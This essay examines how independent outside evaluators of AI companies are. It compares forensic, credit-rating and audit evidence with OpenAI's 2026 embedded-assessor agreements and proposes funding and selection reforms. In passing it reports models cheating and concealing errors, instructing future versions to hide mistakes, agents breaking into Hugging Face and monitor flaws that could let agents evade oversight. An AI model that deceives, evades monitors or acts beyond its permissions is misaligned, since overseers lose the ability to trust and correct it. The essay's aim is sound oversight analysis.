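Later experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 German psychologists and psychology students to assess the credibility of an allegation of child sexual abuse. Each participant worked for the defence, for the side supporting the prosecution, or for the court. Credibility ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups, but participants working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence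 against the allegation than those on the prosecution's side. A structured method for comparing rival explanations, which intelligence analysts use to avoid tunnel vision, did not significantly reduce this difference.

More than half of these participants were still students, and they received a €5 or €7 voucher, so their tie to the client was probably weaker than a professional's. The sample was also too small to detect a slight shift in the ratings. Otzipka and Volbert describe another experiment in which letters from the opposing sides produced no allegiance, and a study of abuse cases in which allegiance appeared mainly when the evidence was ambiguous. Allegiance seems to be a real tendency when the evidence is open to interpretation, though some studies don't find it.

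The German result also shows that a report can be unbalanced even when its overall verdict is fair. An evaluator could rate an AI system's risk the same as other evaluators do and still fill the report with reassuring examples, which would mislead a reader who skips the rating.

### Choosing a reviewer who already agrees

If honest reviewers disagree, a client can get a favourable report without influencing any of them. For example, five evaluators might estimate the chance that a new model could help a novice make a dangerous virus at 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. The company has read their earlier reports and hires the evaluator who would say 10%. The public then reads 10%, although the average of the five estimates is 20%. The evaluator sincerely believes the estimate and would have given it to anyone who asked.

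Reviewers also choose their clients. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 American forensic psychologists about whom they would work for in death penalty cases. Most (140) would work for either side or the court, 42 would take no such case, and six would work only for the court. The other 18 would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and none would do the reverse.

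On a nine-point scale of support for the death penalty, the 18 averaged 2.0 and the 140 averaged 3.3. Strong opponents were therefore more likely to work only for the defence or to take no part. Neal had also expected strong supporters to work only for the prosecution, but found none who did. The survey measured what the psychologists were willing to do, so it can't show whether their opinions would have affected their conclusions.

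A researcher who thinks AI companies are reckless might refuse to work for them. The companies would then be choosing reviewers from a friendlier group, even before they rejected anyone.

These differences affect which remedy will work. Random assignment prevents a client from picking the most agreeable reviewer and makes leniency less useful for winning the next contract. But it didn't prevent bias in the forensic experiment, where experts were randomly assigned to a side and still leaned towards it.

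### Grades paid for by the borrower

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged the investors who read its ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies and other borrowers that issue the bonds. Its rival Moody's already charged issuers. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's change.

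When investors paid S&P, its bond ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers instead, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The increase occurred only for bonds where S&P could expect a larger fee or the issuer was less creditworthy, so charging issuers seems to have raised ratings only where there was something to gain from leniency.

Higher grades are not necessarily less accurate. Investors may prefer a harsh grade, since it can get them a better interest rate, so S&P may have been too strict when investors were its customers. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, gives another argument for issuer-pays, which is that a contract between an agency and an issuer should make it easier for the issuer to share non-public information. Better information could explain some higher grades for weak borrowers, whose prospects are hardest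 to judge from outside, but it is less clear why it would raise grades where the fee is larger.

Two further studies, which Duflo and colleagues cite, come closer to separating leniency from information. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors and found that their ratings of the same company differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt sold to investors. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with new business, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades, so the agency evidently knew enough to give better ratings than the ones it sold.

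Ownership can have a similar effect. Two investment firms, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) reports that Moody's rated bonds more favourably than S&P did when the issuer was a company in which either firm had an important stake. The difference was larger when the stake was bigger or the investor had held it longer. An AI evaluator that shares a large investor with a developer could have the same problem, even if it doesn't charge the developer anything.

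The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that issuer-pays gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that lower-rated securities defaulted more often over ten years, even in the mortgage markets at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis. This shows that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order, but not that the grades matched the actual risk of default. If the grades implied default rates of 1% for the best-rated securities and 5% for the next group, but the actual rates were 10% and 30%, the order would still be correct. Likewise, an AI evaluator who halves every risk estimate can help a customer choose the safer of two models, but will mislead anyone deciding whether either is safe enough to release.

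### Fees and long relationships in financial audits

The usual cautionary example from company auditing is Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. According to Tech Policy Press, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. This is much weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, because a single case can't show how often auditors give in and because Andersen stood to lose consulting fees as well as its audit fee. Tech Policy Press also says that empirical work on auditing finds a systematic bias in management's favour, but it doesn't say how large the bias is.

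Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which put auditors under a new oversight body and restricted what else they could sell to the companies they audit. Companies still hire their own auditors. Three former heads of the American securities regulator had argued for compulsory rotation, which makes a company change its auditor after some years, but Congress left it out. The United Kingdom requires rotation for listed companies.

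An auditor who works with a client for a long time learns where problems are likely to be, but also becomes more attached to the client and its fees. Duflo and colleagues think financial auditors may need assignments of more than a year because learning a company's books takes so much work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* makes a similar point about AI, where each new evaluator has to learn the developer's own systems.

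The Gujarat experiment suggests that rotating auditors achieves little by itself. Plants there already had to change audit firms after three years, and 29% of readings were still falsely compliant. A plant that must replace its auditor can look for another lenient one.

### When reputation keeps a reviewer honest

The best argument that having clients pay their reviewers can work is that a favourable report is worthless if nobody believes it. An issuer pays for a rating because investors trust the agency, so an agency that sells good grades will eventually lose that trust and, with it, its customers.

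The risk of exposure restrains a reviewer more when it has more clients. Suppose a reviewer has n clients who all pay the same fee. A harsh report loses one client, while a lenient report keeps that client but loses all n if the public finds out. Leniency is then more profitable unless the chance of exposure is greater than 1/n. A reviewer with 50 clients has reason to be honest if that chance is above 2%, while one with four clients needs it to be above 25%. If the reviewer has only one client, no risk of exposure is enough, because a harsh report would lose the same fee that exposure would.

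This assumes that clients abandon a reviewer known to be lenient. In Gujarat, the regulator thought the audits useless and reviewed them mainly as a formality. Plants needed a report on file, whether or not anyone believed it, and many wanted a lenient auditor. Even there, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more.

Concern for their reputations evidently didn't stop the two largest rating agencies, S&P and Moody's, from inflating ratings of mortgage securities. Both reached settlements with the American government over those ratings, as *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) recounts. Reputation should restrain reviewers more in a market with a few large ones, since each has many clients and a valuable name to protect. It likely failed here partly because an agency collects its fee when it rates a security, while investors may not discover a mistake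 for years. When several agencies make the same mistake, investors also have no better agency to turn to.

Reputation is most useful as a check on paid reviewers when readers pay attention to who wrote a report and mistakes soon come to light. A company that tests smoke alarms may well meet both conditions, because people notice when an alarm fails. It is less clear that an AI evaluator does. If an evaluator says that a chatbot won't reveal its hidden instructions, strangers will probably test the claim within days. If it says that a model is unlikely to help a terrorist, nothing may happen for years, even if the judgement was wrong.

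### How far the evidence applies to AI

AI evaluators have very few potential clients. An evaluator with four, as in the calculation, would lose a quarter of its income by offending one. Tech Policy Press warns that a small assessor may come to rely on regular contracts from a single company. Evaluators are also few, which could strengthen their position, because a company that dismisses a strict one may struggle to find another with the same skills. But companies can often go without an outside assessment unless rules require one, as the European Union's code of practice for AI does in some cases.

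Allegiance probably affects AI evaluators more than it affected the experts in the courtroom studies, because AI evaluators have no agreed standard. A Gujarat auditor compared a reading with a legal limit, such as 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre of smoke. No comparable limit exists for how often a model may deceive its users. An evaluator has to decide which tests to run, what counts as deception and whether three worrying examples in a thousand are many or few. The forensic experts favoured the side that hired them more on the test that left more to their judgement, so we might expect an evaluator's client to have at least as much influence. Nobody seems to have tested whether this finding carries over to AI evaluation.

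An AI evaluator's work should be easier to check than a factory emissions test, because emissions vary from day to day, while a company can keep an exact copy of a model and let a second team repeat the test. But a second team usually doesn't have permission to do so. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* notes reports that developers limit what evaluators can learn about a model and give them very little time. If the first evaluator misses a flaw after three days with limited access, a reader can't tell whether it was lenient or just rushed.

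Evaluators also need access. The Gujarat auditors could largely count on it, because a plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that AI developers decide who may examine their models. Paying evaluators from a central fund would therefore remove only part of their incentive to be lenient.

Banning payment for favourable results, one of the minimum conditions in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, would not be enough either. The forensic experts earned the same $100 a file whatever they concluded, and many still favoured their side.

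The fall in pollution may be the result least likely to carry over to AI. Plants became cleaner because an honest report could lead the regulator to shut them down. An honest report on an AI system may embarrass its developer, but the developer will change what it does only if a regulator, a customer or its own management acts on the report.

### Has anyone compared paid and unpaid AI evaluations?

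No published study appears to test whether AI evaluators reach different conclusions when the developer pays them. The closest work on AI is a simulation, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, which models "evaluator capture", where evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue become less reliable sources of information. The designers built this dependence into the model and removed the usual delay in publishing results, so the simulation shows the effect in its most extreme form. It can show how capture might spread, but it isn't evidence that any real evaluator is captured.

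The same paper gives a real case of a company with unusual control over its results. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes between anonymous answers. Private trials can inflate a score even if the leaderboard treats everyone fairly. If 27 variants are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations above their true level. Changing how the evaluator is paid would not remove the advantage a company gains by publishing only that score.

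Comparing existing in-house and outside evaluations wouldn't show whether payment biases reviewers. Company staff may test an earlier version with more time and better tools, so they could find more flaws than an outsider even if they were more inclined to play them down. Companies also choose which outsiders to fund. If the funded ones wrote more favorable reports, we couldn't tell whether the money had changed their views or the company had picked them for views they already held.

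*Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?* (2008) made a similar comparison for tests that predict whether offenders will commit another crime. It combined studies of three such tests, including the Static-99. The correlation between test scores and new offences was 0.37 in studies by the tests' designers and 0.28 in studies by independent researchers. The designers may have used their tests more skilfully, or they may have made choices that favoured them. In either case, the designers' figures overstated how well the tests worked for other people.

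A proper experiment on AI would give evaluators the same unchanging model with known flaws, and decide at random whether the developer or a neutral fund paid each of them. The researchers could then compare how many flaws each group missed and how serious it said the others were. Finding enough evaluators would be difficult. With 15 evaluators in each group, each doing one test, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation, which is larger than the biggest effect among the forensic experts. It could easily miss a smaller bias, and a developer could then cite the result as evidence that its payments do no harm.

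## How independent are the outside evaluators of AI companies today?

Nobody has run that experiment, so the best public evidence of AI evaluators' independence is the terms they work under. Several sets of terms appeared in late 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders nearly the same access as employees.

### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to control the pace of AI development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same that day, according to thezvi.

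Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains the reasoning behind such pledges. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Some of the worst risks may arise long before then, while the company's own staff are using the model. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, which an evaluator can't check by questioning the model. For example, the company's monitors may not cover every place where the model is running. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

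Apollo Research hoped to become an embedded evaluator, so it stood to gain if companies accepted this argument. But the argument is about what a final test can and can't reveal, which readers can judge without trusting Apollo Research.

The pledges left the details open. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned at the end of September that the arrangement "may not amount to much" if evaluators had too little access or too few resources, or if companies ignored their findings when making decisions.

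OpenAI had by then published its own expectations for safety assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they consisted of four areas and seven principles, including time for the company to fix findings before publication. A delay makes sense for a weakness that an attacker could exploit. It is harder to justify if the finding is that the company broke its own safety rules, since publishing that would not help an attacker.

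A second commitment followed on 29 September, when President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. OpenAI describes its own commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

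That is a different promise from Altman's, because an auditor could assess a company's safety controls from documents and a few interviews, without anything like an employee's access. When OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors in November, it cited the accord. thezvi points out that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge, and suspects OpenAI was retreating to the weaker commitment.

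### The November agreements

OpenAI's four assessors have quite different jobs. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. Transluce will examine those tests themselves, and Goodfire studies how models work internally, a field called interpretability. OpenAI's descriptions, which thezvi quotes at length, and the assessors' own announcements give these terms:

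| Assessor | What it examines | Agreed access | What it may publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them | Selected models, including versions from partway through training; relevant code, data and training records; approved staff | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, with its training, test and monitoring records | Findings, subject to redaction |
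| Transluce (six weeks) | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; selected tests; past transcripts; safety documents; some researchers | A report on released models only, subject to redaction |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and training runs | Findings as the work progresses, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

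METR has the most freedom to choose its own questions. In its work on a single OpenAI training run, it sets its own priorities and decides which searches and experiments to try. But OpenAI chose to limit the work to that run, and acknowledges that this is narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. For a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, METR still had to agree the scope with OpenAI.

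Apollo Research will test four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. One reason to test these claims is that OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training for its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

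When evaluators test a company's claims, everyone knows in advance what would count as a failure. But like a red team working from a brief, they may not test for dangers nobody has named.

Transluce's pilot review should show whether OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce can also run some of its own tests on the models, so it does not have to rely entirely on OpenAI's. The two organizations plan a longer assessment in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model. That question may matter more to the public, because even an excellent test does little good if managers ignore a bad result.

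Goodfire has the role furthest from an auditor's. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, which thezvi thinks looks much like contract work. This help may well make the models safer, but someone who helps fix a training run will find it awkward to report later that the run went badly.

### Money and other ties

Transluce has the clearest terms on money. Neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace. METR also accepts access and computing power but no fees.

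Transluce could not do this work without OpenAI's models and equipment, and it hopes to return for the larger assessment, so it has much the same reason as METR to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Free computing is still a weaker incentive than a fee, because it can't be spent on other expenses such as rent.

Apollo Research has worked with OpenAI to stress-test training meant to prevent scheming. Their joint research also found that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour satisfying a grader over doing what users asked. Apollo's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol from July 2026. These collaborations give Apollo useful experience of OpenAI's systems. They also produced some unflattering results, which is mild evidence that cooperation didn't silence it. However, Apollo may now be examining training that includes methods it helped to test, and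 researchers who have already decided that a method works reasonably well may be slower to notice that it has failed.

Goodfire's largest conflict of interest may be a possible sale to OpenAI. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Thezvi takes the refusal as a sign of Goodfire's motives, and it does suggest that the company wants more than money. But if OpenAI might make another offer, Goodfire's owners would have a financial reason to stay on good terms with it.

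OpenAI's published protocols also have a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period usually stops people from moving between two organisations for some time, which could weaken an assessor's incentive to please a future employer. It could also protect the company. AI companies worry that evaluators working inside them might take secrets to rivals, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Transluce says OpenAI may screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are legitimate concerns, but screening also gives OpenAI a chance to turn away an assessor it expects to be difficult.

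### What OpenAI can keep out of a report

Apollo Research says OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". OpenAI may still ask Apollo Research to remove the evidence for an unfavourable finding if the finding is also confidential.

Suppose Apollo Research finds that 12 of 40 training runs rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. OpenAI could not object to the conclusion just because it was embarrassing, but it could ask Apollo to remove the number of runs, the tasks and how OpenAI calculated the rewards. The published report might then say only that training sometimes rewarded concealment, and readers couldn't tell whether this happened in one of the 40 runs or 30 of them. Apollo could at least explain that the redactions had made its conclusion harder to assess.

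UA.News reports that OpenAI can also withhold information from the assessors for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property protection. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because it could be unfavourable, but this is harder to enforce than the same restriction on redactions. Apollo Research can object if a paragraph it wrote is removed, but if OpenAI says that a set of records would take too long to extract, Apollo Research may have no way to check.

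A further rule, called attestation, covers conversations with employees. Apollo Research can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor was switched off for a week in October. The engineer could be wrong, so seeking confirmation before publishing is sensible. If the monitoring records show a gap, Apollo Research can report it without OpenAI's agreement. If the records are outside the agreed scope and OpenAI refuses to confirm the gap, the public would learn only that OpenAI had declined to attest to something. The rule is a reasonable way to guard against rumour when the assessor can inspect the records, but it makes reporting much harder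 when the assessor can't.

OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo Research interviews, though Apollo may suggest people. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo must go through OpenAI for any follow-up on confidential information. If other employees contact Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

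A short list of interviewees can easily leave out the person who knows about a problem. Suppose five of a company's 1,000 employees know that a safety test failed. Even if the company picks 20 people to interview at random, the chance that the list includes any of the five is about 10%. If the company deliberately avoided those five, the chance would be zero, and the assessor would see a similar list either way.

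Transluce has a different safeguard. It can ask for more access during the pilot, and it will report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. A public record gives OpenAI a reason to grant requests unless it has good cause to refuse, but Transluce can't request a document it doesn't know exists.

The ban on publishing results about models that exist only inside OpenAI may have the largest effect of these restrictions. If OpenAI decides that a model is too dangerous to release, Transluce cannot publish its findings about it. This could well happen, since ITPro reports that OpenAI has already decided not to release its next Astra model because of safety worries.

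Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside management will read the full results. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to executives and then to the committee, or raise a concern with the committee directly. Committee members could compare the full report with the public version and ask why a passage was removed. But the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, so outsiders have to trust it to act on what it reads.

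### Are these terms better than the old ones?

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 made the agreement's own terms confidential, so an evaluator bound by that clause needed permission to tell readers how the company had restricted its work. Apollo Research and Transluce are now allowed to describe such restrictions publicly, which is probably the clearest improvement. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot.

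Some assessors have also gained more control over their conclusions. In 2025, OpenAI reviewed and approved its assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Checking for accuracy can prevent mistakes, but it also lets a company dispute an interpretation until the assessor softens it. Transluce now has editorial control, and Apollo Research can publish its own conclusions, although OpenAI may still remove some of the evidence.

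Assessors already had some deep access before the November agreements. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early versions as well as the final release candidates. For GPT-5, some assessors could also read the model's reasoning or test versions with fewer safeguards. Under the November agreements, assessors also get material about how OpenAI made and supervised the models, such as training data, rewards and records from its monitors. This lets them investigate why a model deceives people, as well as whether it does.

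TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, of why access to training data matters. An evaluator may find that a model lets people shut it down. Only someone who can see the training data can tell whether the model does so in general or was trained on material that taught it to pass that particular test.

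Embedding can also reduce an evaluator's freedom to publish. Evaluators can publish independent tests of a released model without OpenAI's approval, but an embedded assessor who uses internal documents to study the same model must show OpenAI the report first. An organisation that does both kinds of work will need to record where it learned each fact, or OpenAI could claim that a finding from public testing depended on confidential information.

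### Two reviews at OpenAI in the summer

Outsiders had already worked inside OpenAI before the September pledges. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI gave the three investigators of July's Hugging Face break-in two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total.

METR's August report on the incident described about 1,200 agents that had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Three investigators working all six days would each have had to read almost 3,900 items a day to cover everything. The investigators used AI agents for much of the analysis, and one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the output from these agents was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". He also said researchers lacked good ways to understand what many AI agents are doing when they work together.

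The investigation still has some value despite these difficulties. An investigator who finds a message in which an agent plans an attack can read and check it. The larger risk is that the investigation missed something, because the humans had no practical way to reread everything the agents had passed over. The company under investigation also limited the investigators to six days, even if it never interfered with what they wrote.

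In a separate pilot between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to review the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. CNA reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. Company staff accompanied them on site, and they had to leave their OpenAI devices on the premises.

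METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions out of the monitoring system, and another might have let OpenAI's coding agents bypass security restrictions and act with all of their users' permissions. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, though neither group had verified this.

This is good evidence that two outsiders with limited access can find serious flaws that a company has missed. But the public learned much less than OpenAI, which received a 61-page report. The evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. Readers of the summary would therefore have trouble telling whether the published flaws were typical or just the ones OpenAI was willing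 to discuss.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic made its pledge first, but TecnoAndroid describes OpenAI as apparently the first company to put the idea into practice. That could be true only of the new programmes, because METR had already examined several companies from the inside, and its spring report drew on an embedded red-teaming exercise.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and information about how the company used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR published the joint report.

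METR examined the companies at a set time instead of waiting for each to release a model, and it plans to repeat this periodically. This changes the incentives, because its findings are less likely to arrive just before a launch, when companies least want them.

The companies controlled non-public information, but the study still reached an unwelcome conclusion. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it found that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without any human knowing. A company might have objected more strongly to this finding if it had been the only one involved. METR's summary describes AI companies in general, so it gives customers no reason to leave any particular company. Combining the results may make companies more willing to take part, but it also makes the published report less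 useful for comparing them.

METR cannot make a company join the next round, and it has to rely partly on what companies show it. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to cheat and to conceal misbehaviour, a finding based partly on internal incidents that OpenAI had shared. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported this behaviour, because it suggested that the company would also catch more dangerous tendencies.

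The next month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. One incident doesn't refute METR's judgement, which was about whether OpenAI could detect catastrophic misalignment. But the reasoning is weak in one respect, because dangerous behaviour may be much better hidden than ordinary cheating, and a company could catch nearly all of the cheating but little of the dangerous behaviour. An evaluator who sees only the incidents the company passes on also can't tell how many the company's monitors missed.

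Outside evaluators have raised public concern about Anthropic too. Boise State Public Radio mentions a report on the company's use of AI to speed up its own model development, which added to worries that AI systems might soon build more powerful ones with little human help. Like METR's joint report, it suggests that evaluators can publish alarming findings even when companies control their access, but neither report shows how much the evaluators had to leave out.

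### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Before the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information. All three had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators.

The three former employees have all publicly criticised the new programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Mikita Balesni wrote that during the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, even though Altman had already promised employee-like access. He asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" and says nobody had a good answer. Korbak called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

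People a company has just dismissed may well judge it harshly, and the public can't examine what they allegedly shared. But their criticism of the programme doesn't depend on that dispute. Transluce, which agreed to the terms and has a reason to defend them, also says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

If the dismissals make other employees cautious, the assessments will also get worse. An employee talking to an assessor has to guess which facts are within the agreed scope, and the safest course is to answer only the question asked. Assessors would then hear fewer of the half-formed worries that can lead to a discovery.

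### Is limited access better than none?

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessments are very narrow in scope and that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She asked people to imagine being an employee without Slack who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

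Her comparison is fair as a test of Altman's words, since he chose to promise employee-like access. But an assessor may not need every employee privilege to answer a narrow question. Someone checking whether a training method rewards deception needs the training records far more than a year of office messages. Slack messages could matter a lot to someone investigating whether managers had ignored a warning, because people tend to discuss warnings informally before anyone writes a report.

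As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce's follow-up may come closest, because it would examine how test results inform release decisions. Mother Jones objects more broadly that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and has given each of them different terms. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Different jobs require different access, but separate negotiations also let a company offer better terms to the assessors it finds easier to work with.

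OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors may ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says the company is giving access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims. Critics also see some value in this. thezvi calls the four organisations good choices and notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily. Nathan Calvin, another critic of METR's narrow scope, considers the collaborations reasonable if they are a first step towards broader ones.

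Limited access is most useful when it turns up a flaw. The vulnerabilities that METR and Redwood found in the summer were real no matter how closely staff escorted the two researchers, and OpenAI could fix them. When an assessor finds nothing, how much that result shows depends on what the assessor was able to examine.

One clear attempt would disprove Apollo Research's claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. But suppose models made such attempts in only one of the past ten months, and OpenAI and Apollo Research choose two of those ten months for Apollo Research to examine, without knowing which month had the attempts. Even if Apollo Research catches every attempt in the records it reads, it has an 80% chance of finding nothing.

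## Which arrangements would make criticism of AI more independent?

OpenAI chose its four embedded assessors, agreed a scope with each and kept the right to redact their reports. Someone outside the company could have made any of those decisions instead. Proposals for more independent criticism differ mainly in which decisions they take away from the company: who pays the critic, who chooses it, what it examines and who may publish. If a company loses control of only one of these, it can often get the same result through another.

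### A fund that every company pays into

In Tech Policy Press, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie propose that the leading AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion. An independent non-profit would run the fund, partly because competitors that pool money can run into antitrust law.

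An assessor could then write a harsh report on a company without losing income, because the fund would decide who gets the next job. Koivula and Tlaie also propose a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

If contributions are voluntary, though, a large contributor can threaten to leave. Suppose the fund collects $125 million a year, $50 million of it from one company. Losing that company would cost the fund 40% of its income, so the administrators would have a strong reason to avoid assessors the company dislikes. A compulsory levy would remove the threat. From January 2027, Illinois will charge large AI developers a share of what it costs the state to run its AI safety law. That money will go to a state agency, not auditors, but a state could collect an assessment levy the same way.

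Under a levy, the companies would still share an interest in gentle assessments, which they could pursue through seats on the fund's board. With contributions linked to capital spending, the fund would also shrink if its assessors persuaded companies to build less. This probably gives assessors only a weak incentive to soften their findings, since one report is unlikely to change the industry's spending much.

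A fund could also pay for tools that evaluators now get from the company under review. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models, which OpenAI supplied free. The model the investigators used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A $10 million contribution would pay for that much access 25 times, and investigators could spend the money on another company's model.

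### Choosing the evaluator by lot

Paying evaluators from a fund does little good if the company still picks them. In the earlier example, five evaluators' honest estimates of a model's risk run from 10% to 30% in steps of 5 points. If a third party draws one by lot, the estimates will average 20% over many assessments, but any single estimate could still be 10% or 30%. The chance of an estimate within 5 points of 20% is 60% with one evaluator and 80% with the average of two. Drawing two is therefore worth the money when an important decision depends on the estimate.

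Companies will want to refuse an evaluator who might leak secrets or who also advises a rival. But if a company may refuse one of the five without giving a reason, it will refuse the one who would say 30%, and the average will drop from 20% to 17.5%. With two refusals it will drop to 15%. The third party could judge each company's reasons for refusing, or at least publish how many evaluators each company turned away.

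A lottery also can't correct a mistake that all five evaluators share, so whoever decides which evaluators qualify may influence the results more than the draw does.

The third party could also set the scope of the red-teaming. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues drew on 26 interviews and observed three public red-teaming events. They object that such events let the public test only systems that companies have already built, and they want red-teamers to examine the organisation behind a model as well as the model's answers. For a medical chatbot, the third party could ask patients and nurses which failures they fear and include those in the brief, even if the company hadn't thought of them.

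### Government evaluators

Unlike a private fund, a government can pay evaluators from taxes and require by law that they get access. The first draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI moved in this direction. According to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, it named the AI Office, the EU's own regulator, among those who could test the riskiest models before release.

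Governments have their own interests, however. They want domestic companies to succeed, and they may use the same models in their departments or armed forces. Their policies also change. President Biden's 2023 executive order, as Singh and colleagues describe it, required developers of the underlying models to red-team them and share the results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An evaluator with a budget fixed for several years and the right to publish without a minister's approval would be better protected from such changes.

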